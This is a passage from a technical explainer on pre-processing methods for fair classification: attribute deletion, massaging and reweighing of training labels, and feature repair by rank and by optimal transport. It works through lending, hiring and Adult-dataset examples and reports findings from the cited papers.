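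The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) measured the effect of deleting the sex attribute from the Adult dataset. A model that used sex to predict high incomes had a parity gap of 0.193 and an accuracy of 85.3%. Without sex, the gap was 0.174, about a tenth smaller, and the accuracy was 84.9%. The dataset still contained features closely related to sex, such as marital status.

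The CDEI also tried deleting race from artificial recruitment data. The parity gap fell from 0.327 to 0.267, and accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.4%. On both datasets, deletion improved parity less than it improved equalized odds, which compares people with the same true label. The equalized odds gap fell from 0.128 to 0.074 for income and from 0.133 to 0.064 for recruitment. One likely reason is that the models had been favouring one group more than its members' other features justified, and deletion removed part of that excess. The groups still differed in their features and true labels, which is enough to maintain a parity gap. The CDEI concluded that deletion does little harm but is insufficient by itself.

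Employers who use language models to screen CVs face the same problem, but a CV has no column for sex or race that they could delete. An employer can remove the name and pronouns, but schools, clubs, addresses and word choice may still point to a candidate's sex or race. Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), tested several leading language models on hiring decisions. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could also infer a candidate's background from subtle cues such as the college attended, and this affected their decisions even though their written reasoning showed no sign of it.

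## Reweighting and relabelling the training data

Deleting the protected attribute leaves the labels unchanged. If past decisions favoured one group, a model can still pick up the pattern through proxies, as the retrained lending model did. A data owner can instead change how the labels relate to A, so that positive labels are equally common in both groups, and let users train whatever model they like. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) proposed weighting the records to get accurate models whose predictions are independent of a yes-or-no attribute. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) compared weighting with changing some of the labels and with repeating or dropping records.

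They want demographic parity and, ideally, fairness through unawareness, since openly favouring one group may create legal liability. They therefore use A only to prepare the training data. They also want to keep the overall share of positive decisions the same, because banks have limited money to lend and universities have limited places.

### Massaging, reweighing and sampling

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the methods with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, so the label gap (the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels) is 0.4.

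The method they call massaging changes labels. The data owner first trains a model to estimate each person's chance of a positive label. The owner then relabels the rejected women with the highest chances as hired, and an equal number of hired men with the lowest chances as rejected. With n₁ and n₀ for the sizes of the groups and n for the total, the number of pairs to relabel is

label gap × n₁ × n₀ / n

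In the example, the formula gives 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1 pair. The owner relabels one rejected woman, whose estimated chance of a positive label was 40%, and one hired man, whose chance was 69%. Three people in each group now have a positive label. Picking borderline cases is meant to limit the loss of accuracy, but the method still puts false labels into the data. For the Adult dataset, where the label gap between men and women is 0.1945, the formula gives about 2,100 pairs, or 8.6% of all labels.

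Reweighing leaves the labels alone and gives each record a weight that depends on its group and label:

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if labels were independent of A, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence therefore get more weight.

| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted number |
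|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men hired | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When a learning algorithm cannot handle weights, the owner can instead repeat some records and drop others until each combination reaches its weighted number. The owner can choose these records at random, which is called uniform sampling, or use preferential sampling, which means choosing borderline records on the theory that discrimination affects borderline candidates most.

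All these methods guarantee only that the labels are independent of A in the training data, up to rounding and chance variation. Kamiran and Calders say only that if a model is trained on such data, "it is likely that its predictions will be (more) discrimination-free as well", and they use experiments to support this.

### The original experiments

Kamiran and Calders altered only the training records. They measured accuracy and the parity gap on separate, unaltered records, which stand in for the deployment population.

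Deleting the protected attribute served as a baseline. For a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset, this barely changed the parity gap, which went from 0.165 to 0.167. On Dutch census data, where the label was whether someone had a prestigious occupation, it nearly halved the gap, from 0.349 to 0.179.

Preferential sampling did much better on the Adult dataset. The decision tree's gap fell from 0.165 to 0.033, and its accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Another model, which classifies each person by the seven most similar records, went from a gap of 0.179 to 0.001 without using sex in its predictions.

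Accuracy fell less than theory suggests it would with cruder methods. Kamiran and Calders prove that, starting from a perfect predictor, each percentage point of reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least s points, where s is the smaller group's share of the population. In the lending example s is 0.5, so closing a gap of 30 points lowers accuracy by 15 points, which is the 30 wrong decisions out of 200 mentioned earlier. For an imperfect predictor whose decisions are changed at random, the loss is smaller, because it is multiplied by 2 × accuracy − 1. For the decision tree, this formula gives a loss of about 3.1 points for the reduction in the gap that preferential sampling achieved. The actual loss was 1.75 points, which suggests that concentrating on borderline cases helps preserve accuracy.

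But the results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. The methods had more effect on unstable algorithms, such as decision trees, whose predictions change a lot when the data change a little. To test this, Kamiran and Calders massaged the data and varied the number of similar records a model uses for each prediction from 1 to 19. Using more records makes the model more stable, and accuracy and the parity gap both rose as the number increased. Massaging and preferential sampling generally offered a better balance between high accuracy and a small parity gap than reweighing and uniform sampling, though reweighing kept accuracy high.

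Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) found a similar dependence when they compared 13 approaches to fair classification in *Through the Data Management Lens*. They tested the approaches that work before or after training with five kinds of model. The results of methods that change the data varied noticeably with the model, but the results of methods that adjust a finished model's predictions did not. That variation is a problem for data owners, who do not control which model a downstream user will choose.

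### Balanced labels with an unchanged parity gap

The lending example shows that this hope can fail badly. Of the 100 applicants in group 1, 65 repay, and of the 100 in group 0, 35 repay. Reweighing assigns a weight of 0.769 to the repayers in group 1 and the non-repayers in group 0, and 1.429 to everyone else. Each group then has a weighted total of 50 repayers and 50 non-repayers, so the labels are balanced.

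But the lender forecasts repayment from location. The north contains 60 repayers from group 1 and 15 from group 0, with a total weight of 67.6. It also contains 20 non-repayers from group 1 and 5 from group 0, with a total weight of 32.4. The weighted repayment rate is therefore 0.676 in the north and 0.324 in the south. The most accurate rule is still to approve applicants in the north and refuse those in the south, so the parity gap among real applicants is still 0.6.

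The other methods fare no better:

| Training data | Positive labels in the north | Positive labels in the south | Label gap | Parity gap of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 25% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Massaging | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reweighing | 67.6% | 32.4% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Preferential sampling | 65% | 35% | 0 | 0.6 |

Each method pulls the two forecasts towards 50%, but a decision changes only if a forecast crosses the cut-off. The Adult dataset has many more features than this example, so more people are probably close enough to the cut-off for a small shift to change the decision about them. The shift also matters more when the lender uses the forecast itself, for example to set an interest rate. Reweighing reduces the difference between the groups' average forecasts from 0.30 to 0.21.

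The example rules out even accuracy-driven fairness, the weaker of the two guarantees described earlier, because the most accurate predictor violates demographic parity.

The massaging formula calls for the owner to relabel 15 pairs. In group 1, 50 of the 80 northerners and none of the southerners then have positive labels. In group 0, all 20 northerners and 30 of the southerners do. The equal-rates rule approves the same numbers. The labels satisfy demographic parity by treating neighbours from different groups differently, which a model that uses only the address cannot do.

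Reweighing can also make A useful for prediction when it wasn't before. In the original data, an applicant's group adds nothing to the forecast once the lender knows the location. In the reweighted data, the repayment rate among northerners is 61.8% in group 1 and 84.8% in group 0. If A is still in the table, an accurate model will therefore score applicants from the same location differently depending on their group, and the lender loses fairness through unawareness without gaining demographic parity. An owner who reweights the data should also delete A before publishing them.

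### When balancing makes the features independent

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) worked out a condition under which joint balancing, which uses the same weights as reweighing, succeeds. Balancing only the groups or only the labels is not enough. The lending data already have groups of equal size and equal numbers of positive and negative labels, but the label gap is still 0.3. Balancing one can even unbalance the other. In an example from the paper, a quarter of the records have positive labels, and one group has all of these and a third of the negative labels. That group makes up half of the data at first, but two thirds after the labels are balanced.

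Let Q stand for probabilities in the reweighted data. Multiplying each record's probability by its weight gives

Q(x, a, y) = P(x | a, y) × P(a) × P(y)

and summing over the labels gives the distribution of features within a group:

Q(x | a) = Σ P(x | a, y) × P(y)

The right-hand side still contains a, so the features generally still depend on A. But suppose X ⊥ A | Y in the original data, meaning that among people with the same label, the features carry no information about the group. Then P(x | a, y) equals P(x | y) and the group drops out of the sum, so X ⊥ A holds in the reweighted data. By the proof given earlier, every predictor that uses only X then satisfies demographic parity on that data. Schrouff and colleagues state the result for one component of the features, but the algebra is the same for all of X. They add that, apart from unusual cases, balancing will not produce this independence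 when the condition fails.

The lending example does not meet the condition. Among the applicants who repay, 92% of group 1 live in the north, compared with 43% of group 0.

A modified example meets the condition. Suppose that 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 repay, and that in both groups 75% of the repayers and 25% of the non-repayers live in the north. With 100 applicants per group, 65 in group 1 and 35 in group 0 live in the north. The weights are now 0.625 for the more common combinations of group and label, and 2.5 for the rarer ones. In the reweighted data, half of each group lives in the north, so the north rule has a parity gap of zero.

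Among real applicants, the gap is 0.30. The weights change how much each record counts in training but not where anyone lives, and the gap of a rule based on addresses depends only on where applicants live.

If X ⊥ A | Y holds among real applicants, every predictor from X satisfies equalized odds. Its parity gap is then the difference between the approval rates of repayers and non-repayers, multiplied by the difference in base rates, by the formula given earlier. For the north rule, the gap is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. So when base rates differ, the condition that makes reweighing work on the reweighted data also prevents any useful predictor from X from satisfying demographic parity in the original population. When base rates are equal, all the weights are 1 and reweighing changes nothing.

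Under this condition, reweighing does remove the benefit of using column A. Suppose A is still in the data. Before reweighing, the most accurate rule is to approve all of group 1 and none of group 0, which is right 80% of the time and has a gap of 1. Afterwards, the repayment rate is 75% in the north and 25% in the south for both groups, so A no longer improves the forecast. The most accurate rule is now the north rule, with an accuracy of 75% and a gap of 0.30. Schrouff and colleagues prove that Y ⊥ A | X holds in the reweighted data whenever the condition is met, so the most accurate predictor does not need A. In this example, deleting A would have taken less effort and led to the same rule.

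### When the deployment population is itself balanced

Reweighting is a better tool when the link between A and Y comes only from how the data were collected and is absent in the population where the model will be used. The reweighted data then resemble that population, so a gap of zero in the data carries over to it.

Schrouff and colleagues created this situation with images of handwritten digits. They added a strip of red or blue noise to each image and trained neural networks to tell low digits from high ones. In the training data, the colour matched the digit's class at least 90% of the time, but in the test data the two were unrelated. Networks trained on the original data were 71.7% accurate on the test data, with an equalized odds gap of 0.539 between the colours. Balancing the training data raised accuracy to 88.0% and reduced the gap to 0.018. Because colour and class are unrelated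 in the test data, a predictor that satisfies equalized odds there also satisfies demographic parity.

Balancing helped less when this set-up changed. When the strip's colour depended partly on the digit itself, which breaks the condition, the gap was 0.554 even after balancing. When the task was to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, balancing by gender and hair colour reduced the equalized odds gap only from 0.243 to 0.125. The researchers suspect this was because other attributes were correlated with both.

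Balancing can even create a new dependence. In a simulation by Schrouff and colleagues, a feature was independent of A, and the label depended on both. Balancing made the label independent of A but made the feature depend on it.

The lending example can show the same effect. Suppose half of each group lives in the north, and past staff gave positive labels to 90% of northerners and 70% of southerners in group 1, but to only 30% and 10% in group 0. Any rule based only on location has a parity gap of zero among real applicants, so deleting A would be enough. But in the reweighted data, northerners make up 41% of group 1 and 59% of group 0. A user who tested a rule that accepts only northerners on those data would find a gap of 0.19 that does not exist among real applicants, and might make the model less accurate to remove it.

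### FairWASP and other variants

Reweighing gives the same weight to everyone who shares a group and a label. FairWASP, which Xiong and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead weights each record separately, keeping the label gap within a set limit while changing the data as little as possible. It measures change by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least amount the records' values would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. Xiong and colleagues prove that whole-number weights are optimal, so the data's owner can publish an ordinary table in which some records are repeated and others are left out. Users can train any model on this table. Like reweighing, however, FairWASP balances labels and gives no guarantee about a model's predictions.

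A data owner could balance the features directly by weighting each example by P(a) × P(x) / P(a, x), which makes X independent of A in the reweighted data whether or not Schrouff and colleagues' condition holds. But a lender would still learn the north rule, as with the shuffled column described earlier, and the rule's gap among real applicants would still be 0.6. To make features independent of A for real applicants, the owner has to change the feature values and apply the same change to each new applicant.

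Other variants target different definitions. Kamiran and Calders say that requiring equal rates is often too strict. For example, they accept that a car insurer may refuse cover because of past accidents, even if this turns away more men than women. They suggest allowing differences that such features explain, which is the idea behind conditional parity. The owner can do this by computing the weights separately for each value of the explanatory features R. In the original lending example, if R is location, every weight is 1, because repayment does not depend on the group within each location.

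Jiang and Nachum, in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), base the weights on a model's predictions. They train a model, measure how far it violates a chosen fairness definition, which can be demographic parity or equalized odds, then adjust the weights and train again. This addresses the main weakness of reweighing, since the procedure responds to the gap in the predictions. However, the weights suit one particular model, so the data's owner cannot compute them once for all future users.

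Developers can also combine balancing with a penalty during training. Schrouff and colleagues show that if the penalty enforces equalized odds on the balanced data, the predictions also satisfy demographic parity on that data. But the wrong combination can make a model worse. They trained models to predict whether customers would find product reviews helpful, after adding an artificial attribute to the text. A penalty on dependence between predictions and the attribute worked well on the original data. On the balanced data, moderate penalties made accuracy less consistent across populations, and accuracy was lower overall. Balancing had linked useful features to the attribute, so the penalty also removed useful information.

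### Reweighing on privacy-protected synthetic data

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested reweighing and seven other fairness methods on artificial records that a data owner might publish to protect people's privacy. The records satisfied differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect what the owner publishes. The generator achieves this by adding random noise. A number called the privacy budget sets the strength of the protection, and smaller budgets require more noise.

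They used four datasets: Adult, the COMPAS records of Florida defendants, a newer set of census records from Utah, and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. They generated synthetic versions at 12 privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20, trained three kinds of model, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. They tested every model on real records. For comparison, they trained models on the real data, with and without the fairness methods.

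Reweighing was the most stable of the three methods that change the training data. It reduced the parity gap across the datasets with a moderate loss of accuracy, and the privacy budget made little difference to how it compared with the alternatives. It did less for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people with positive labels. With a second generator, it narrowed the parity gap on the Adult dataset but made equal opportunity worse. This fits the method, whose weights remove the overall link between group and label but do not target errors.

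This benchmark included two other methods that change the data. One alters feature values and had little effect. The other replaces the features with a learned representation. It often brought the parity gap close to zero, but it reduced accuracy far more and occasionally produced data with only one label, which no model could be trained on.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi show the results for reweighing only in plots. Their statistical tests pool the fairness methods, so they do not show how much reweighing contributed. Compared with training on the private synthetic data alone, adding a fairness method reduced the parity gap by 0.088 on average and narrowed it in 74.4% of about 21,000 paired comparisons. The equal opportunity gap fell by an average of 0.119, but the difference between the groups' accuracy rates rose by 0.020.

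Methods that adjust the finished model's decisions did best overall. On a score that combines predictive performance and fairness, the better of two such methods beat the best method that changes the data in 72.8% of comparisons. The average advantage was small, at 0.020 on a scale where zero is ideal. Both methods adjust decisions according to a person's group, so they give up fairness through unawareness. An organisation must also apply them wherever it uses the model, which a data owner cannot ensure by publishing a dataset. An owner could instead use a generator that enforces fairness and privacy together, but Angelozzi and Arcolezi leave that comparison to future work.

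## Changing the features until the groups look alike

Reweighting doesn't change future applicants' features, so the north rule's parity gap remains. Data repair changes the features of both past and future applicants until the features have the same distribution in every group. Every predictor that uses only the repaired features then satisfies demographic parity, by the proof given earlier. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) introduced a repair method that much later work builds on, and a test of whether a dataset needs repair.

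### Certifying that no predictor can have a large gap

Feldman and colleagues describe the test as a problem for two people. Alice makes decisions with a secret algorithm. Bob must find out from the data alone whether the algorithm could have a disparate impact. If Bob cannot predict A from X, they argue, then no algorithm that uses only X can treat the groups very differently.

They measure how well X predicts A by the balanced error rate (BER), the average of the error rates in the two groups. If G is a guess at a person's group, then

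BER = ½ [P(G = 0 | A = 1) + P(G = 1 | A = 0)]

Guessing everyone's group correctly gives a balanced error rate of 0, and guessing by coin toss gives 0.5. The ordinary error rate is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. If 90% of applicants belong to group 1, someone who always guesses group 1 is wrong only 10% of the time. Their balanced error rate is still 0.5, because they are wrong about everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1.

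Any yes-or-no decision can double as a guess at the group: guess group 1 for the people it approves and group 0 for the rest. The balanced error rate of this guess is

½ [1 − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) + P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)] = ½ (1 − parity gap)

so the parity gap equals 1 − 2 × BER. It also works the other way round, since a lender could approve exactly the people whom some method assigns to group 1. The largest parity gap that any predictor can produce from X is therefore 1 − 2 × the lowest balanced error rate.

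In the lending example, the best guess is that northerners belong to group 1 and southerners to group 0. This guess is wrong for 20% of each group, so the lowest balanced error rate is 0.2 and the largest gap is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is the gap of the north rule. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, prove that the lowest balanced error rate is always half of one minus the statistical distance between the groups' features. This makes the bound equivalent to the earlier one, but easier to use. Computing the distance directly is hard with dozens of columns, but anyone with the data can train a model to predict A and count its errors.

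Feldman and colleagues also derive a threshold for the 80 percent rule. Let β be the share of group 0 that a lender approves. If the lender violates the rule, group 1's approval rate is at least β / 0.8 = 1.25β. The parity gap is then at least 0.25β, and the balanced error rate is at most

1/2 − β/8

If the best guess at the group has a balanced error rate above this threshold, no predictor that approves a share β of group 0 can violate the 80 percent rule. For the north rule, β is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.475. The best guess has a balanced error rate of only 0.2, so the data fail the test.

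The method's weak point is β, which describes the decision rule rather than the data and which Bob has to estimate. A certificate issued for one value of β does not cover more selective rules. Suppose the groups differ in only one feature, which 2% of group 1 and 1% of group 0 have. The lowest possible balanced error rate is 0.495. For a lender who approves 30% of group 0, the threshold is 0.4625, so the data pass. But an employer who hires only people with that feature hires from group 1 at twice the rate of group 0. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes uninformative as β approaches zero. The Facebook audience described earlier, with 1.9% of the men and 0.1% of the women, corresponds to a balanced error rate of 0.491, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

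The certificate also requires Bob's guess to be the best possible, or close to it, because a crude model may miss patterns that Alice's algorithm can use. Feldman and colleagues tested the procedure with three kinds of classifier on original and repaired versions of three datasets. Some datasets that passed led to ratios slightly below 0.8, but none led to ratios far below it. They point out that better learning algorithms, which can pick up subtler proxies, also make the test more sensitive.

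### Replacing each value according to its rank

When a dataset fails the test, its owner can repair it. For a single numerical feature, the owner first finds each person's rank within their own group. The owner then looks up the value at that rank in every group and gives the person the median of these values. In symbols, a person from group a with the value x receives

median over all groups g of Q_g(F_a(x))

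where F_a(x) is the share of group a with a value of at most x, and Q_g turns a rank back into a value for group g.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. The women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and the men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's mean, ahead of about 98% of the group. The repair gives both of them 625, the median of the two scores, which is their midpoint. After the repair, each group has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

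The repaired score is independent of A because it depends only on a person's rank within their group, and every group has the same share of its members at each rank. The method also keeps the total change in scores as small as possible, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which FairWASP uses to choose weights. The method does not change the labels, so a user can still learn what predicts them.

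The repair keeps the order of people within each group but not between groups. A woman who scored 600 gets a repaired score of 512.5, while a man who scored 450 gets 550. If a school admits everyone with a repaired score of at least 550, it admits women who scored at least 650 and men who scored at least 450. A single cut-off on the repaired scores therefore has the same effect as separate cut-offs for women and men on the original scores.

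The groups used for ranking can differ from the protected groups. Feldman and colleagues mention the Texas rule that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas. It ranks students within their school, and school is correlated with race. The rule makes admission rates equal across schools but doesn't guarantee equal rates across races, because students of different races in the same school may still have different chances of being in the top tenth.

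### Partial repair

A full repair can make the features much less useful for prediction, so Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial one. The data owner chooses a number λ between 0 (no change) and 1 (full repair). Their geometric repair moves each value the fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value. With λ = 0.5, the woman's 750 becomes 687.5 and the man's 500 becomes 562.5. A combinatorial version uses only values that already occur in the data, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group, which geometric repair never does.

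Del Barrio and colleagues point out that a repair can move the groups closer together without making them harder to tell apart. Suppose the scores of group 0 are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and those of group 1 between 90 and 100. A geometric repair with λ = 0.8 moves them to 36–46 and 54–64. The groups are closer, but a cut-off of 50 still separates them perfectly, so the largest possible parity gap is still 1. The gap begins to fall only when λ exceeds 8/9.

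They propose random repair instead. For each person, the owner uses the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original value. The largest possible gap is then at most 1 − λ for any data. The drawback is that two people with the same features and the same group may receive different values by chance.

On the Adult dataset, random repair worked somewhat better. With logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, random repair needed a λ of 0.3 to satisfy the 80 percent rule after allowing for sampling error, and the model misclassified 20.7% of the records. Geometric repair needed a λ of 0.55 and had an error rate of 21.4%. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, both methods needed a λ of 0.5, but the error rate was 19.3% with random repair and 20.8% with geometric repair.

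### Results on three datasets

Feldman and colleagues tried their method on three datasets, making 20 partly or fully repaired versions of each:

- The Ricci data cover 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam that became the subject of a US Supreme Court case. The protected attribute was race.
- The German credit data describe 1,000 borrowers, whom the researchers divided into younger and older people at age 25.
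- The third was the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute.

Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness by how well a classifier predicted the labels, using one minus the balanced error rate, so that 50% is no better than tossing a coin. All three datasets violated the 80 percent rule before repair and satisfied it afterwards, though some partly repaired versions favoured the group that had previously been at a disadvantage. On the Adult data, full repair lowered usefulness only from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, it lowered usefulness from about 72% to 50%, so the repaired features no longer helped to predict who was a good borrower. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the decisions recorded in the datasets.

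The Ricci data contain no independent evidence of who would make a good officer, so the researchers treated everyone who had scored at least 70% on the original exam as deserving promotion. Their measure of usefulness for this dataset is therefore how closely the repaired scores agree with the exam that the repair was supposed to correct. The same problem arises whenever past discrimination has affected the labels, and Feldman and colleagues note that lower accuracy may then be desirable.

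The small loss on the Adult data was measured after the researchers had removed all unordered categories, including marital status, because the method requires values that can be put in order. A data owner who repaired the numerical columns but left marital status in the table would still have a strong proxy for sex and no guarantee of parity.

The method can handle several protected attributes by treating each combination, such as non-white women, as a separate group. Repairing the Adult data for race and sex together reduced its usefulness about as much as the more damaging of the two separate repairs. Feldman and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dataset, which has enough people in each combination to estimate ranks.

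Developers can use the method through AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit that calls it Disparate Impact Remover. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a set of fact sheets on fairness methods, lists this version as compatible with any model but limited to a protected attribute with two values. The original method changes only the features, although the sheet lists it as changing labels.

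### Features repaired one at a time

Feldman and colleagues prove that a repaired feature is independent of A. When a table has several features, they repair each one separately, which does not make the features jointly independent of A.

For example, in the eight-person population of Lechner and colleagues, described earlier, the two features behave like fair coin flips that always agree in group 1 and always differ in group 0. Each feature taken alone has the same distribution in both groups, so the method changes nothing, and the largest possible parity gap stays at 1.

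Less artificial data can have the same problem. Suppose an employer gives two tests whose repaired scores follow the same bell curve in both groups, but the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 in group 1 and zero in group 0. If the employer requires an above-average score on both tests, a third of group 1 passes but only a quarter of group 0, a ratio of 0.75. The disparity is larger if the employer is more selective. If the average of a candidate's two scores must be at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, 4.2% of group 1 and 1.7% of group 0 qualify. An employer might adopt either rule without intending to discriminate.

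Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, state that repairing each feature separately is "insufficient to guarantee" independent predictions, though they accept that it worked well on the datasets Feldman and colleagues used. They instead repair the features in sequence. They adjust the first feature for A. For the second, they estimate each person's rank among people in the same group with the same repaired value of the first feature, and assign the value at that rank in the second feature's overall distribution. They repair each later feature in the same way, conditioning on all the earlier ones. If the estimates are right, the repaired features are jointly independent of A.

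Johndrow and Lum applied this repair to records from Broward County in Florida, to predict whether people would be arrested again within two years of release. Models trained on the original data without race gave very different predictions for different races. After the repair, the predictions had nearly the same distribution for each race, and accuracy fell only slightly. They chose demographic parity for this task because they distrust rearrest as a label. Police arrest African American drug users at several times the rate of white users, although public health researchers estimate that both groups use drugs about equally. A model that predicts arrests accurately may therefore predict poorly who commits crimes.

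### Repairing all features together with optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Here, each applicant is a point whose coordinates are their features. If the groups are equally large, the data owner pairs each person in group 1 with a person in group 0 so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible, then moves both partners to their midpoint. The two groups now occupy the same points, so the features are jointly independent of A. Mathematicians call the resulting distribution the Wasserstein barycenter of the two groups. With only one feature, this pairing matches people of equal rank, and the result is the same as with the method of Feldman and colleagues.

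The coin flips show how this differs from separate repair. A person from group 1 with two heads can be paired with a person from group 0 who has heads and then tails. Moving both to the midpoint keeps their first flip as heads and puts their second halfway between heads and tails. Pairing everyone else the same way preserves the first flip and erases the second. The flips no longer identify a person's group, but half of the original information remains.

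del Barrio and colleagues explain why it makes sense to move people as little as possible. Suppose that the chance of a positive label changes gradually with the features, by at most K for each unit of distance. Then the repair raises the error rate of the best predictor by at most

2√2 × K × (root mean square distance moved)

compared with the best predictor that has the original features and A. This is only an upper limit, as they acknowledge, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

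Real groups are rarely the same size, so one person may have several partners. Averaging the resulting positions gives each person a single new value but leaves the two groups slightly different. To get an exact match, del Barrio and colleagues split each person into several weighted copies, one for each partner. They compared both versions with separate repair on the Adult dataset, using five numerical features. They trained two models on unrepaired records and tested them on 2,500 repaired records. The ratio in the table is the women's rate of positive predictions divided by the men's.

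| Repair | Ratio, logistic regression | Error | Ratio, random forest | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 20.6% | 0.48 | 16.8% |
| Each feature separately | 0.94 | 21.3% | 1.09 | 21.5% |
| All together, one averaged value | 0.94 | 21.8% | 1.10 | 22.7% |
| All together, weighted copies | 1.00 | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% |

The weighted copies gave exact parity and the lowest error of the three repairs. But the ratios have a margin of error of about 0.1, so the results for separate repair are also compatible with parity, and the gap in its guarantee seems to have done little harm on these data. The weighted copies were certain to give a ratio of exactly 1, because the researchers calculated the transport plan from the same 2,500 people they tested it on. A real applicant can receive only one decision, so if a model approved some of a person's copies and refused others, the lender would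 have to choose among them at random.

A repair works less well on people whose data were not used to design it. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) describes a repair learned from a small research sample and then applied to a larger archive. The repair was meant to achieve a form of conditional parity by making age and working hours in the Adult data independent of sex among people with a similar education. It reduced this dependence about fourfold in the research sample but only about threefold in the archive. The paper suggests that the sample did not fully represent the rest of the data. A lender whose applicants change over time would face the same problem.

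The Wasserstein distance also requires a meaningful distance between values, which features such as marital status do not have. *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (Farokhi, 2021) instead measures the change to the data by statistical distance, so the size of a repair depends on how many records change, not on how far they move. Finding the best repair becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. Its unknowns are the probabilities, for each group, of changing one combination of feature values into another.

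Farokhi describes this as much easier to compute than a Wasserstein barycenter, but the number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations and lead to about 2 million unknowns, while twenty lead to more than 2 trillion. Farokhi's example uses two features from the Adult data, weekly working hours and years of education. After a full repair, their distributions are identical for men and women. After a partial repair that allows a statistical distance of 0.1, men and women look similar at long working hours, but women still predominate at short ones. Farokhi gives upper limits on the loss of accuracy but does not measure it.

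### The cost in the lending example

Johndrow and Lum point out that the method of Feldman and colleagues does not work for features with only two values, such as location in the lending example. It would turn every "north" into one value and every "south" into another, which leaves location's relationship with A unchanged. The owner has to change only some people's records, and can choose them at random.

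In group 1, 80 people live in the north. The owner picks 30 of them at random and records them as southerners. In group 0, the owner picks 30 of the 80 southerners and records them as northerners. Half of each group is now recorded as living in the north, so recorded location is independent of A. The next table shows how many people repay on average.

| | Recorded as north | Of whom repay | Recorded as south | Of whom repay |
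|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 37.5 | 50 | 27.5 |
| Group 0 | 50 | 22.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

The north rule, applied to the repaired records, approves 50 people from each group. Its parity gap is zero, but it makes the right decision for only 120 of the 200 applicants, so accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. It gives each applicant the same chance of approval as the equal-rates rule described earlier, and no rule with a zero gap is more accurate in this example. The loss therefore comes from demographic parity itself, not from a poor repair. A general lower bound on the error, discussed below with learned representations, extends this point to other data.

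The repair also changes what the lender can learn from a record. Of the applicants with "north" in their repaired record, 60% repay, but the rate is 75% in group 1 and 45% in group 0. The lender will therefore lose more money on the borrowers it approves from group 0.

The owner also has some choice about whose records to change. Instead of changing 30 in each group, the owner could leave group 1 alone and record 60 southerners from group 0 as northerners. The total is still 60 records, the minimum that works, and accuracy is again 60%. But the north rule would approve 80% of both groups instead of 50%, which a lender with limited funds may be unable to afford.

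### Long-term insurance

Insurers could use optimal transport to make customers' features independent of a protected attribute A, such as race. Lim and colleagues describe how to do this for the long-term policies discussed earlier, whose price depends on several predicted rates. The insurer transforms the features once, estimates every rate from the transformed features, and calculates the premium from these rates, so it does not have to correct each rate separately.

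Age needs special treatment because it affects both the rates and the number of years the insurer will pay. Lim and colleagues leave customers' ages unchanged, since altering them would raise other fairness concerns. They therefore guarantee only that if the insurer quoted every customer the premium for the same age, such as 60, the quotes would have the same distribution in every group. The premiums that customers actually pay can still differ between groups, for example if one group tends to buy insurance later in life.

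The proposal covers only continuous features, because transport plans are generally not well defined for categorical ones. This is a serious restriction in practice. Lim and colleagues also give an example of pricing long-term care insurance, which uses the method of fixed probabilities described earlier instead of transport. Of the 18 features besides race in that example, 13 are categorical, such as marital status and whether the person has ever smoked. They have not tested the transport procedure on data.

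### Why repair needs to know each new person's group

Repair depends on A even after training. In the test-score example, a score of 500 becomes 437.5 for a woman and 625 for a man, so nobody can repair a new score without knowing the person's sex. Feldman and colleagues remove the protected attribute from the features their classifiers use, but they acknowledge that the repair process "does still get to know" it.

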